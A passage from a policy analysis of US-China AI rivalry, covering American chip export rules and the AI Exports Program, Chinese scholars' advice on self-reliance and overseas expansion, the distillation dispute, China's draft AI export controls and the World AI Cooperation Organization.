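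CICIR's forecast was more accurate about chips outside China. In November 2026, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licenses for chips going to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Exporters and data centers have to check who owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

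The rule also extends license requirements to all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if they report to the government. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule, which BIS says it never enforced, from the regulations 18 months after the repeal announcement.

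Yao and Li had described the trade that this rule targets. A company called Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia, installed them in data centers there and leased the computing power to foreign customers, so the hardware never had to enter China. They doubted that Washington could stop this, because users anywhere can reach a chip through a private network even when its location is known. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring data centers to check their customers, but customers can also hide behind shell companies.

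By late 2026, China could legally buy better American chips than in May 2025, but Chinese companies found it harder to rent American chips abroad. CICIR's slogan was a poor predictor of this mixed outcome because it implied that Washington could change the controls only as a whole and in one direction.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

The "widen the source" half has a simpler history. Trump's order of 23 July 2025 aimed to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, as quoted by CyberScoop. Kratsios explained the reasoning at CSIS a week later. During Trump's first term, he had traveled the world asking ministers to "rip and replace" Huawei's telecoms equipment, which he found very hard. He believed Western technology was better, but that Washington had never put together a package other governments could easily buy. He said it would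 be a really big problem if most countries ran on an adversary's AI.

The Commerce Department launched the program on 21 October 2025, the order's 90-day deadline. On 16 March 2026 it announced the call for proposals, open from 1 April to 30 June. The department invited "pre-set consortia", standing teams of companies that can supply all five layers of a package: chips and servers, data pipelines and labeling, models, security, and applications for particular fields such as health care or education.

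Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that an American company must lead each consortium, no company under Chinese control may join, and the package must exclude Chinese technology at every key layer. Hardware meets the American-content requirement if at least 51 percent of its value is American. The company that owns the model must be at least 51 percent American-owned, as must any company that adapts an open-weight model for the package.

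Applicants also had to name a target country or region and identify their foreign competitors there. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* notes that an application was stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", which currently means China. CICIR's description of an ecosystem without China was polemical in May 2025, two months before the order, but a year later it was a fair summary of the application form.

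Consortia that Commerce selects get introductions to foreign governments, faster export license reviews and priority for federal financing. Yao and Li expect this to create government-backed national exporters, and think Washington will use them to influence where computing power goes without inspecting every sale. They also note that the commerce secretary chooses the consortia in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy, which they think makes the program an instrument of foreign policy.

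They compare it with a draft BIS rule that leaked to Bloomberg in early March 2026. Buyers anywhere in the world would have faced checks that grew with the size of the order:

| Size of order (Nvidia GB300 chips) | Reported requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possible exemption, with checks on the customer |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Prior approval from the American government |
| More than 200,000 for one entity | Security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI |

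The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, after chip shares fell and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said. Yao and Li still treat it as a guide to American intentions. They write that Washington is becoming the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure and charging for access.

Their prediction has partly come true. No worldwide licensing system has replaced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule names only five extra countries. But Washington makes large deals with individual governments, as it did with the United Arab Emirates, which removed Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced a partnership with Qatar that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips.

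The export program has moved more slowly. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by July. On 16 November Commerce selected the first 33 consortia, whose packages American commercial diplomats will offer from a "menu". By then the administration had started writing "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. From 30 November companies could also apply as "on-demand" consortia, which form for a single deal and need to supply only the layers it requires.

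Sixteen months after the order, the program had a catalog of approved sellers, but the November announcement covers designations rather than sales. Some of the sellers may not have needed the help. Salesforce, which confirmed its place that week, says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration might approve deals that the industry would have pursued anyway. If so, Chinese analysts may be crediting the program with sales that American companies would have made without it.

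The timing in November did fit CICIR's formula, since the 33 consortia and the new restrictions on overseas data centers were announced on the same day. The Chinese technology site ITHome therefore covered both in one article, *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, which also cited a report that Washington planned a list of more than 25 "national champions" to help American AI companies win foreign customers.

### From customer to dependent

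Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo of Fudan focus more on what happens after the sale. They argue that a country that takes the American package gets technology, skilled people and computing power, but also accepts American standards. Because chips and data centers are hard to replace once in use, the country's infrastructure comes to depend on American technology. The country then loses its say over standards, supply chains and data handling, and ends up spreading rules that Washington wrote alone. In Cai and Wang's terms, a commercial division of labor turns into a hierarchy with the United States at the top.

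They see Pax Silica, the State Department's supply chain grouping, as the diplomatic side of this. It began with old allies such as Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Israel, and Washington was also courting the UAE and India. Cai and Wang conclude that Trump has dropped the Biden-era idea of an alliance of democracies, and that a country now counts as a "trusted partner" if it connects to the American stack and obeys American export controls.

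Under the Tech Corps, which American officials presented at an AI summit in India in February 2026, Washington plans to send American technicians to help developing countries use American AI hardware and software. Cai and Wang expect the Tech Corps, along with training programs and investments by companies such as Microsoft and Google in Africa and Southeast Asia, to make users everywhere so used to American systems that they depend on them.

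American officials want much of what Cai and Wang describe. William Kimmitt, the commerce under secretary who runs the trade agency, said the program would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure is built on American "technology, standards, and values". His mention of values complicates Cai and Wang's claim that the alliance is no longer ideological. They also quote the AI Action Plan's call for open models based on American values, a few paragraphs after saying that Trump no longer sorts friends from enemies by values.

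Cai and Wang don't give enough evidence that countries that buy the American stack come to depend on it, because they don't follow any country through that process. The best support is Kratsios's trouble persuading ministers to remove Huawei equipment, which shows that infrastructure is hard to replace, although that example involves Chinese technology. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce official, told Axios in June 2026 that cheap Chinese models and infrastructure could become a "Huawei model on steroids", leaving countries reliant on systems that do not work with American ones. The Fudan scholars fear the same kind of dependence on American systems.

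The strength of the mechanism probably depends on the layer. Chips come with software such as Nvidia's CUDA, and programmers who have built on it would have to redo much of their work to switch. Models are easier to replace, particularly open-weight ones. A customer could in principle run a Chinese model on American chips, and would then depend on Washington for computing power but little else. Cai and Wang write about AI, chips and data centers as if they were all equally hard to replace.

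*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London institute Chatham House, agrees with the Chinese think tanks about what Washington wants. It describes a plan to make partners dependent on American AI ecosystems, much as offices came to depend on Microsoft's software. Its figures also show that partners have few alternatives. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the European Union's planned "gigafactories", even with France's own projects, would add perhaps 2 percent of global supply.

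But customers, unlike dependents, can look for other suppliers, and Chatham House doubted that major markets would be comfortable with the arrangement. The EU, India, Canada and Brazil had already committed to relying less on foreign technology, whether Chinese or American. Chatham House also thought that American open-weight models, if they appeared, would let countries like Britain build something of their own.

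Events in 2026 supported both views. In June, 35 countries signed a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" under Pax Silica, and in August the State Department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies. Jacob Helberg, the former USCC commissioner who is now an under secretary of state, called the push for digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", as Cai and Wang would expect. But Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE who came to Washington for the Pax Silica event, described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy", even though the UAE had taken the American package, removed Huawei's equipment and invested heavily.

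The June controls on Anthropic's models, which cut off customers abroad, gave buyers a reason to hedge, and the EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted users. The risk intelligence company RANE thought such limits could help Chinese developers win foreign sales (*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Saif Khan, a former Commerce official, expected much of the world to lean somewhat more toward Chinese open-weight models.

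The episode proved Cai and Wang right about the danger of depending on American AI. It also made the lock-in they predicted less likely, because they expected buyers to notice the danger only after they were locked in, and buyers noticed it in June. However, most of the evidence so far is what officials say, and governments that talk about sovereignty may still sign American contracts because nobody else can supply enough chips.

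Yao and Li expect the world to split into two camps, a closed one around the United States and another that has to develop independently. The UAE and the EU, however, seem to be trying to avoid that choice. Cai seems to have noticed, having advised Beijing in August to offer itself as an extra supplier rather than recruit countries to a Chinese side.

### Bans and the distillation accusation

In the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, American media reported that the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models or even a ban. Cai told Guancha that an open ban was only under discussion, but that Washington could achieve much the same result without announcing one. It could put model companies on the Entity List, forbid American firms to host Chinese models, exclude Chinese models from government purchasing, or issue security advisories.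 Each step would make Chinese models riskier and more expensive for American companies, until most stopped using them.

Cai thinks this would backfire. Chinese developers now measure themselves against closed American models and try to catch up. If they were pushed out of the American market, they would instead compete to build a worldwide ecosystem around open models, where they are already strong. Cai says Washington fears this outcome most, but gives no evidence for this in the interview. Cai also does not address how much of the open ecosystem runs through American companies such as Hugging Face, so a ban on hosting would make Chinese models harder to find even for developers outside the United States.

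One of the tools on Cai's list appeared within a month, when three American security agencies issued an advisory on 8 September 2026 accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In February, Anthropic had said that three Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, Kratsios issued a White House memorandum on distillation, a House committee advanced a package of export control bills, and the State Department told its diplomats around the world to warn foreign governments about the practice. These diplomatic warnings come closer to CICIR's "cut the flow" than any chip rule does, because they target the reputation of Chinese AI in other countries.

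The fullest Chinese reply came from Cai's center in May, four months before the advisory. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) first defends distillation as a technique. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced it in 2015. American university projects, such as Stanford's Alpaca, have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate. Chinese officials made the same argument in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters.

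The reply then accuses the Americans of double standards. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Cursor, an American coding tool, launched a model in March 2026 but did not mention that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers found the name in its data.

The first example is stronger than the second. Anthropic's critics can fairly ask why it may train on other people's work without permission and object when others train on its own. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for anyone to build on, so Cursor's fault was not giving credit. The American complaint is about fake accounts and evasion, which the Fudan team reports but does not answer.

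The team's technical argument is better. Distillation can help a model imitate another on particular tasks, but it cannot transfer an efficient design, and DeepSeek developed its own methods to process long texts more efficiently. The team also sees commercial motives behind the campaign. American companies spend billions of dollars to train a leading model, and lose much of the return if a competitor can approach its abilities cheaply. The team is probably right about these motives, but they are also a reason to think that distillation works.

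Near the end, the Fudan team says it expects the American measures to raise the cost of the late stages of training for a time and to leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. This partly concedes that American outputs are useful to Chinese developers, who would not otherwise face that shortage. Two Reuters sources close to those developers called distillation one factor among several, which seems more accurate than either Washington's account or the main body of the Fudan reply.

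## What do they advise Beijing to do at home?

In April 2025, while Washington was discussing whether to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should develop AI by relying on its own technology, focusing on applications, and using the "new whole-nation system", under which the state concentrates money and people on a few priorities. Most of the domestic advice Chinese analysts have published since then elaborates on these instructions. Zhang and Huo (2025) quoted them in People's Daily that August. Zhang Yaqin is a chair professor at Tsinghua University, and Huo Fupeng runs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency.

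This makes it hard to tell advice from description. Lu and Cai, for instance, describe China's response to American pressure, but nearly everything they mention had already happened. The government set up a national AI fund in January 2025 to support Chinese models, chips, computing platforms and specialists, and several provinces followed with funds of their own. Chip and model companies formed an alliance that July. The only direct advice on domestic policy in their conclusion is that China should keep strengthening its own technical abilities.

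Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gives much more specific advice and disagrees with part of the official program. Huang's September 2025 essay is available in English in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*.

### A Chinese supply chain, from chips to models

The argument for self-reliance is that American export controls restrict advanced chips and the machines that make them, so China should learn to make both, along with the software and models that run on the chips. In January 2026 eight government departments set 2027 as the target for a "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026). The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has the same priority. The plan also aims to make innovation more efficient, according to Zhou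 Chengxiong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted in Caixin Global (2025).

Common standards are meant to make it easier to leave Nvidia's CUDA software. Without them, a Chinese company has to adapt its models to each Chinese chip separately. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, nearly ten leading companies founded the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance (模芯生态创新联盟), which aims for common hardware and software standards.

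Huawei has since taken a different route. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the company's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is closer to CUDA than earlier ones, which makes it easier for developers to switch (Chan, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). This is probably quicker than waiting for competitors to agree on a standard, but it keeps an American company's software as the model to copy.

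Lu and Cai come closest to recommending a technical strategy. They describe open-source models that need little computing power as a way of "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车), and call them the most feasible response to the American chip embargo because developers can share code and models online without shipping any hardware.

Chan describes how Chinese companies save computing power. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment, so it needs much less computing power to run than its size suggests. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the calculations a model needs to relate the parts of a long text to one another. Quantization, which American companies also work on, stores parameters as shorter, less precise numbers. This saves memory but can make answers worse if developers take it too far. These methods help Chinese companies manage with fewer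 chips, but having more chips is still an advantage.

### How well has the substitute for Nvidia's chips worked?

In October 2022 Washington restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Lu and Cai, among others, would replace these with Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series.

The main cost comes from manufacturing. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several passes. Every extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer and each one costs more.

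Individual Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's newest, and the linked systems that Huawei builds to compensate use more electricity for the same work.

Lu and Cai cite a CSIS estimate that making chips locally would cost 35 to 65 percent more. The estimate dates from May 2022, before the ban, and covers chips in general. Huang is more optimistic, writing that the Ascend 910B reached about 90 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 at a lower cost. But the A100 came out in 2020, and Huang's comparison covers only running finished models, which is easier than training them.

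Chinese chipmakers have gained a large share of their home market. Nvidia sold at least 90 percent of the AI chips in China before 2023. In 2025 Chinese firms sold nearly 41 percent, about half of them Huawei's, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Some of this growth came from government restrictions on Nvidia. Washington blocked its H20 chip for part of 2025, and Beijing told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy Nvidia chips, according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney.

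Chinese chip production is still small by American standards. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its new chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 of its own. The combined total is a little more than twice the 550,000 Nvidia chips that CAICT listed for the first phase of one American site, xAI's Colossus 2.

The shortage is most visible in training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2×10²⁵ calculations by October 2026, a fifth of the 10²⁶ at which California's AI law begins to apply.

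By late 2026, Chinese chips had replaced many of Nvidia's in China but had not ended the shortage that the ban created. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced wafers fivefold within a year or two. According to Reuters, a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects a working product to take years.

### Applications before breakthroughs

Huang cites the AI Action Plan's goal of global dominance as evidence that the United States wants to win the AI competition outright, but thinks China should aim only at "not losing". China would need to keep up in the most urgent technologies and could otherwise concentrate on what it does well. Huang considers Chinese firms weak at original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") but very good at improving and selling existing technologies (going "from 1 to 10").

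Huang therefore argues that companies should choose the technology, without competition from state-owned firms, and that the state should be the customer. Hospitals, schools, transport systems, energy companies and military contractors would buy AI products, even immature ones, and developers would use the feedback to improve them. Huang also wants local governments to have more freedom to experiment and to help firms find markets, as Shenzhen did for the carmaker BYD.

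The State Council had published a plan along these lines, "AI Plus", less than three weeks before Huang's essay. It sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* points out that neither target can be measured objectively. The targets still matter because provincial officials will want to show progress toward them. The planners also expect wider use to lead to new science, or, in CSET's translation, "demand for new applications eliciting S&T innovation breakthroughs".

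AI Plus came out 34 days after the American plan but was probably not a reply to it, since the State Council barely mentions rivalry with the United States in it and does not mention defense. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who helped draft AI Plus, said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". Zhou's role is one of the few known cases of a named think tank scholar working on the policy itself.

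Pan Jiaofeng, who heads an institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told China Daily in March 2026 that China's use of large models was nearly double America's (Ouyang and Zhang, *NPC deputy Pan Jiaofeng*). Even if the figure is right, heavy use does not show that AI has made Chinese industry more productive, which is the policy's aim.

The case for applications is fairly strong while computing power is scarce, since a company can do a lot with a model that is a few months behind the best. Huang's reasons for caring less about breakthroughs are weaker. One is that China has a tradition of valuing useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. But Chan told Congress that American researchers recognize some of the methods Chinese laboratories have published as real innovations. Huang also argues that China can spend less on its own research because foreign governments can block technologies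 but not basic science. However, much important AI research now takes place inside American companies, which Chan says have become less willing to publish it.

### Objections at home

Huang's main complaint is waste. Fear of "chokepoints", technologies that foreigners can withhold, has led officials to favor basic research. According to Huang, many applied projects were then presented as basic research to get the money, and they often produced papers that industry could not use. Huang's team spent two years studying research institutes and companies in southern and eastern China, and found that scientists and managers there were much less impressed with Chinese technology than the public was.

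This is close to Cai Cuihong's warning about duplicated projects, and the government shares the concern to some extent. An official plan for the electronics industry, also translated by CSET, mentions "rat race" competition (内卷), in which many similar companies wear one another out.

Common standards would reduce the duplication a little, because each chipmaker would not have to build its own software tools. Huang's proposal to give local governments more freedom could increase duplication, since several provinces already have AI funds and each has reason to support its own companies. Huang concedes that loosely supervised local governments may become corrupt, but thinks officials who do nothing are a greater danger.

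The biggest drawback of self-reliance is giving up better foreign chips. Huang opposes the pursuit of complete autonomy and wants China to be "unilaterally open", meaning it should keep working with foreign partners even if other countries close their doors. Huang argues partly on commercial grounds that Chinese companies lose more than American ones when governments treat technology as a national possession, because customers abroad are already suspicious of AI with a Chinese label.

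Supporters of self-reliance can answer that foreign chip supplies are unreliable, as Washington's reversals over the H20 showed. Lu and Cai add that when H20 sales resumed, the American government took about 15 percent of the revenue and Nvidia took market share from Huawei. On this reasoning, every good Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys delays the Chinese alternative. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, has suggested instead that looser American controls could help China become self-reliant.

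Beijing has mostly acted on the first view. In November 2026 it was holding up about 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong, equal to almost half of what Huawei and Cambricon together planned to make that year. Chinese developers have to do without those chips now, and the benefit depends on whether Chinese factories can increase their output as planned.

There is no good reply yet to the objection that emphasizing applications will slow breakthroughs. Lu Chuanying acknowledges that nobody can say how fast breakthroughs will come on the Chinese path. Huang answers that the two countries are in a "stalemate" within one generation of technology, where endurance matters more than originality. That may be true, but Huang was describing the situation in September 2025, and "not losing" is a safe goal only if the leader cannot widen its lead.

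### Rare earths and other leverage

China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, so it can also withhold goods Americans need. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies in which listed firms own 50 percent or more. On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials. Some applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, much as American chip rules cover foreign products. A ministry spokesman tied the controls partly to the blacklist extension, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

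Chinese scholars tend to describe such measures as replies to Washington. Cui Fan, a prominent specialist in international trade law, puts the American rule first and the Chinese controls second in his account of the dispute (Cui, *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*). That order is accurate, but China's controls were so broad that officials had probably been preparing them for more than the ten days between the two.

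Retaliation seems to have worked, at least for a while. In November 2025 both governments suspended their new measures for a year as part of a wider trade truce. China also paused older controls on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which the semiconductor and defense industries use. In November 2026 the ministry extended that pause by only two months, to 27 January 2027 (Global Times, *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items*), so Beijing can renew the threat quickly.

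Robots are the newest example. From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need licenses to export many walking and wheeled robots, their joints and the software that trains them (UA.News, *China to restrict robot exports from December 29*). The ministry cites national security. American regulators banned new foreign models of humanoid robots in July. According to Morgan Stanley, the motors and joints for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and $58,000 from suppliers elsewhere. Tesla uses many Chinese parts in its own robot.

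This kind of leverage weakens with use. Chan, like the USCC, thinks American controls sped up the development of China's chip industry, and Chinese controls likewise give Americans a reason to find other suppliers.

### The draft controls on Chinese AI

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies cannot export or need a license to export. They had long used this list for industries in which China leads, such as rare earths and batteries, so the proposal suggests that Beijing now thinks it has AI technology worth protecting.

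Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the outright bans. They cover AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, models trained on "core data", and agents built for defense or government systems. For other large models, companies would need a license to transfer core technology such as unpublished weights and source code if a model meets any one of three tests:

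- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain measures of performance, use, safety or efficiency.

No released Chinese model meets the first test, and four meet the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans to build models with five to ten trillion parameters, so more of the best Chinese models would meet the second test each year.

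The ministry told Xinhua how it would treat the different ways of taking a restricted model abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, app or programming interface | No license |
| Uses technology that is already public | No license |
| Releases new technology as open source | Automatic license |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
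| Installs the model for a customer abroad | License |

Customers abroad could therefore use Chinese AI freely, but would find it harder to obtain the means to reproduce it.

Experts had some part in preparing the draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported in July that officials had been holding closed talks since June, and that a roundtable of legal scholars had produced an unofficial proposal. The options under discussion ran from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China, and the draft falls between the two. After the draft came out, Chinese analysts told Global Times that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and has to stop core technology from leaking.

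The ministry says the revision is routine, not aimed at any country, and needed because hostile groups could use such technology to attack government systems and infrastructure. That explains the bans on hacking tools well, but not why a model should need a license because it is large or popular. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western restrictions on key technologies. The talks did begin in the same month that Washington put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, but there is no direct evidence of a link.

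Another motive is to keep promising companies Chinese. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Companies have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies to a foreign owner since 16 October 2026, although the rest of the draft has not yet taken effect.

The draft conflicts with some of the advice from Chinese scholars. Lu and Cai recommend open source because nobody can stop code at a border. That limits the Chinese government as much as the American one, which may be why the ministry promises automatic licenses for open-source releases and exempts anything already public. ChinaTalk notes that companies therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Huang's idea of a unilaterally open China is even harder to reconcile with a licensing system.

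*China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes Chinese companies' practical objections. Liu Jing, a lawyer who took part in consultations with the government, said companies wanted to know which tests would decide whether a model is covered. The law firm Han Kun asked how regulators would count the parameters of a model that uses only some of them at a time, as most leading Chinese models do. Researchers at major laboratories asked whether they could still train or run their best models on foreign-owned servers abroad. One person briefed on the talks said that, in the worst case, they might need separate Chinese and foreign versions of the same model.

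Washington's November rule on overseas data centers made the question about servers more urgent. A Chinese laboratory that wants to train its best model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia may soon need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Reuters' source expected Beijing to adopt its rules by the end of 2026 and to explain later how it would apply them.

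## What do they advise Beijing to do abroad?

The October 2026 draft would keep some Chinese AI at home, but the scholars who write about foreign markets want Chinese AI in as many countries as possible. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University put this most bluntly in a September 2025 essay for a university journal, translated as *China's AI Strategy*. According to the translators, Di frequently exchanges views with officials at the state planning agency and the foreign and industry ministries. Di borrows Mao's slogan "encircling the cities from the countryside". In the civil war, Mao's forces built up strength in rural areas before they challenged the cities, and Di sees something similar in Chinese companies giving their models away.

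### The countryside first

According to Di, American companies raise money on the promise of a sudden breakthrough that will make AI superhuman, while Chinese companies earn theirs by selling tools for particular jobs in mines, ports, hospitals and workshops. Di therefore thinks the American boom resembles the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, and expects it to burst between 2026 and 2030.

The second step concerns openness. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies publish theirs. Di says publishing them keeps frustrating American hopes of a monopoly, because it lets other countries "hitch a free ride with China" and draws their developers to Chinese models.

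Di sees a stalemate in chips, with a Chinese counterattack likely within five years. On talent, Di judges that the United States has fewer but better people, while China has more in reserve. Di considers data and cash flow decisive, and more than six billion people live outside China and the United States. Whichever country's AI takes in their data and earns money from them will improve faster, so Di sees these markets as the key to winning.

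Di therefore advises Beijing to use subsidies, cheap finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, with a "land-grabbing" (跑马圈地) mentality and "at a loss if necessary". The products include self-driving vehicles, household robots, smart homes, teaching aids, diagnostic and surgical systems, and even military systems. Di says model developers should keep offering free and open-source models alongside these products. Di cites Chinese manufacturing as a precedent, since it brought down the price of industrial goods worldwide over 30 years.

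Di does not rank countries within this "intermediate" zone or explain how the plan would weaken the United States. The argument seems to be that American companies need foreign customers to justify their enormous investments, and cheap Chinese products would take those customers away.

Di's plan leaves a gap between giving models away and collecting data and revenue. A hospital that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines sends the developer no data and pays it nothing. Data and revenue come from products that a company continues to operate, such as cars, robots and cloud services, so free models help the plan only if they lead customers to those products. Selling at a loss also postpones the cash flow that Di calls decisive, and it gives up the advantage Di claims for Chinese companies, that their customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Rebecca Arcesati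 of MERICS, who introduced the translation, noted that China may have an AI bubble of its own, though its economy tolerates low profits better.

### Open models, training and data centers

Lu and Cai of Tongji University recommend a similar policy but don't describe it as grabbing land. They expect open models, which no embargo can stop, to become the technical basis of a global ecosystem that China builds.

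Most of what they write about foreign policy approvingly describes what Beijing already does. At the United Nations, China promotes a capacity-building plan that offers open models and technical training to developing countries. It has proposed a center for AI applications to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping that includes Russia and several Central Asian states. It also works with Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which Lu and Cai call key nodes, to build data centers and help Chinese model companies expand abroad. Their direct recommendation is that China propose inclusive and practical rules for AI to gain a "normative advantage" (规范优势), meaning influence over what other countries regard as proper conduct.

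The three node countries are closer to Mao's cities than to his countryside, because they are well connected and Washington competes hard for all of them. The UAE has since accepted the American package. In *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a memo for the Hudson Institute in Washington, John Lee (2026) writes that Singapore tends to work with Western companies and limit its reliance on China. For example, the Singaporean telecoms company StarHub works with Huawei and ZTE on research and niche projects but uses Western and Japanese suppliers for its key infrastructure.

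Malaysia has been more receptive. The Chinese company SenseTime agreed with a local firm, G3 Global, to build a billion-dollar industrial park there. Chinese firms can still build in Malaysia, though Washington's November 2026 chip rule will make it harder to equip the buildings with Nvidia hardware.

### The Action Plan and technical standards

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Chinese one. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), available in English from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Its 13 points include digital infrastructure for the Global South, open-source software, common standards for sharing data, and training, according to CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy*.

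Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, called China's plan a charm offensive in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (2025). He thinks Beijing wrote it for foreigners and set out its real competitive strategy in other documents. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* found that the American and Chinese plans were more alike than their language suggested, since both governments want to export AI and both promote open models. They differ mainly in who may buy. Washington favors countries that will join its alliance and align their export controls with its own, while China sets no such condition. But the Chinese plan leaves Beijing some room, because it promises an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology.

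Mok pays more attention to standards than most. The Chinese plan supports writing them at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, whose committees had published more than 150 AI-related standards by August 2025. Governments often copy such standards into their purchasing rules, which helps companies whose products already comply. Mok argues that Beijing also wants to move rule-making from bodies where companies and civil society have a say to bodies where states decide. The United States remains involved in the ITU, however. The agency's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio endorsed her early for a second term.

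Lu and Cai see limits to what diplomacy can do. They write that a country that combines algorithms, data and computing power is better placed to set standards, and China is short of computing power.

By 2026 the plan had begun to produce projects. On 17 July the state planning agency and other departments issued a second plan covering eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describe this period as a move from stating principles to building institutions and carrying out projects.

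### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the July 2025 conference. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xi Jinping announced the organization the next day and, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

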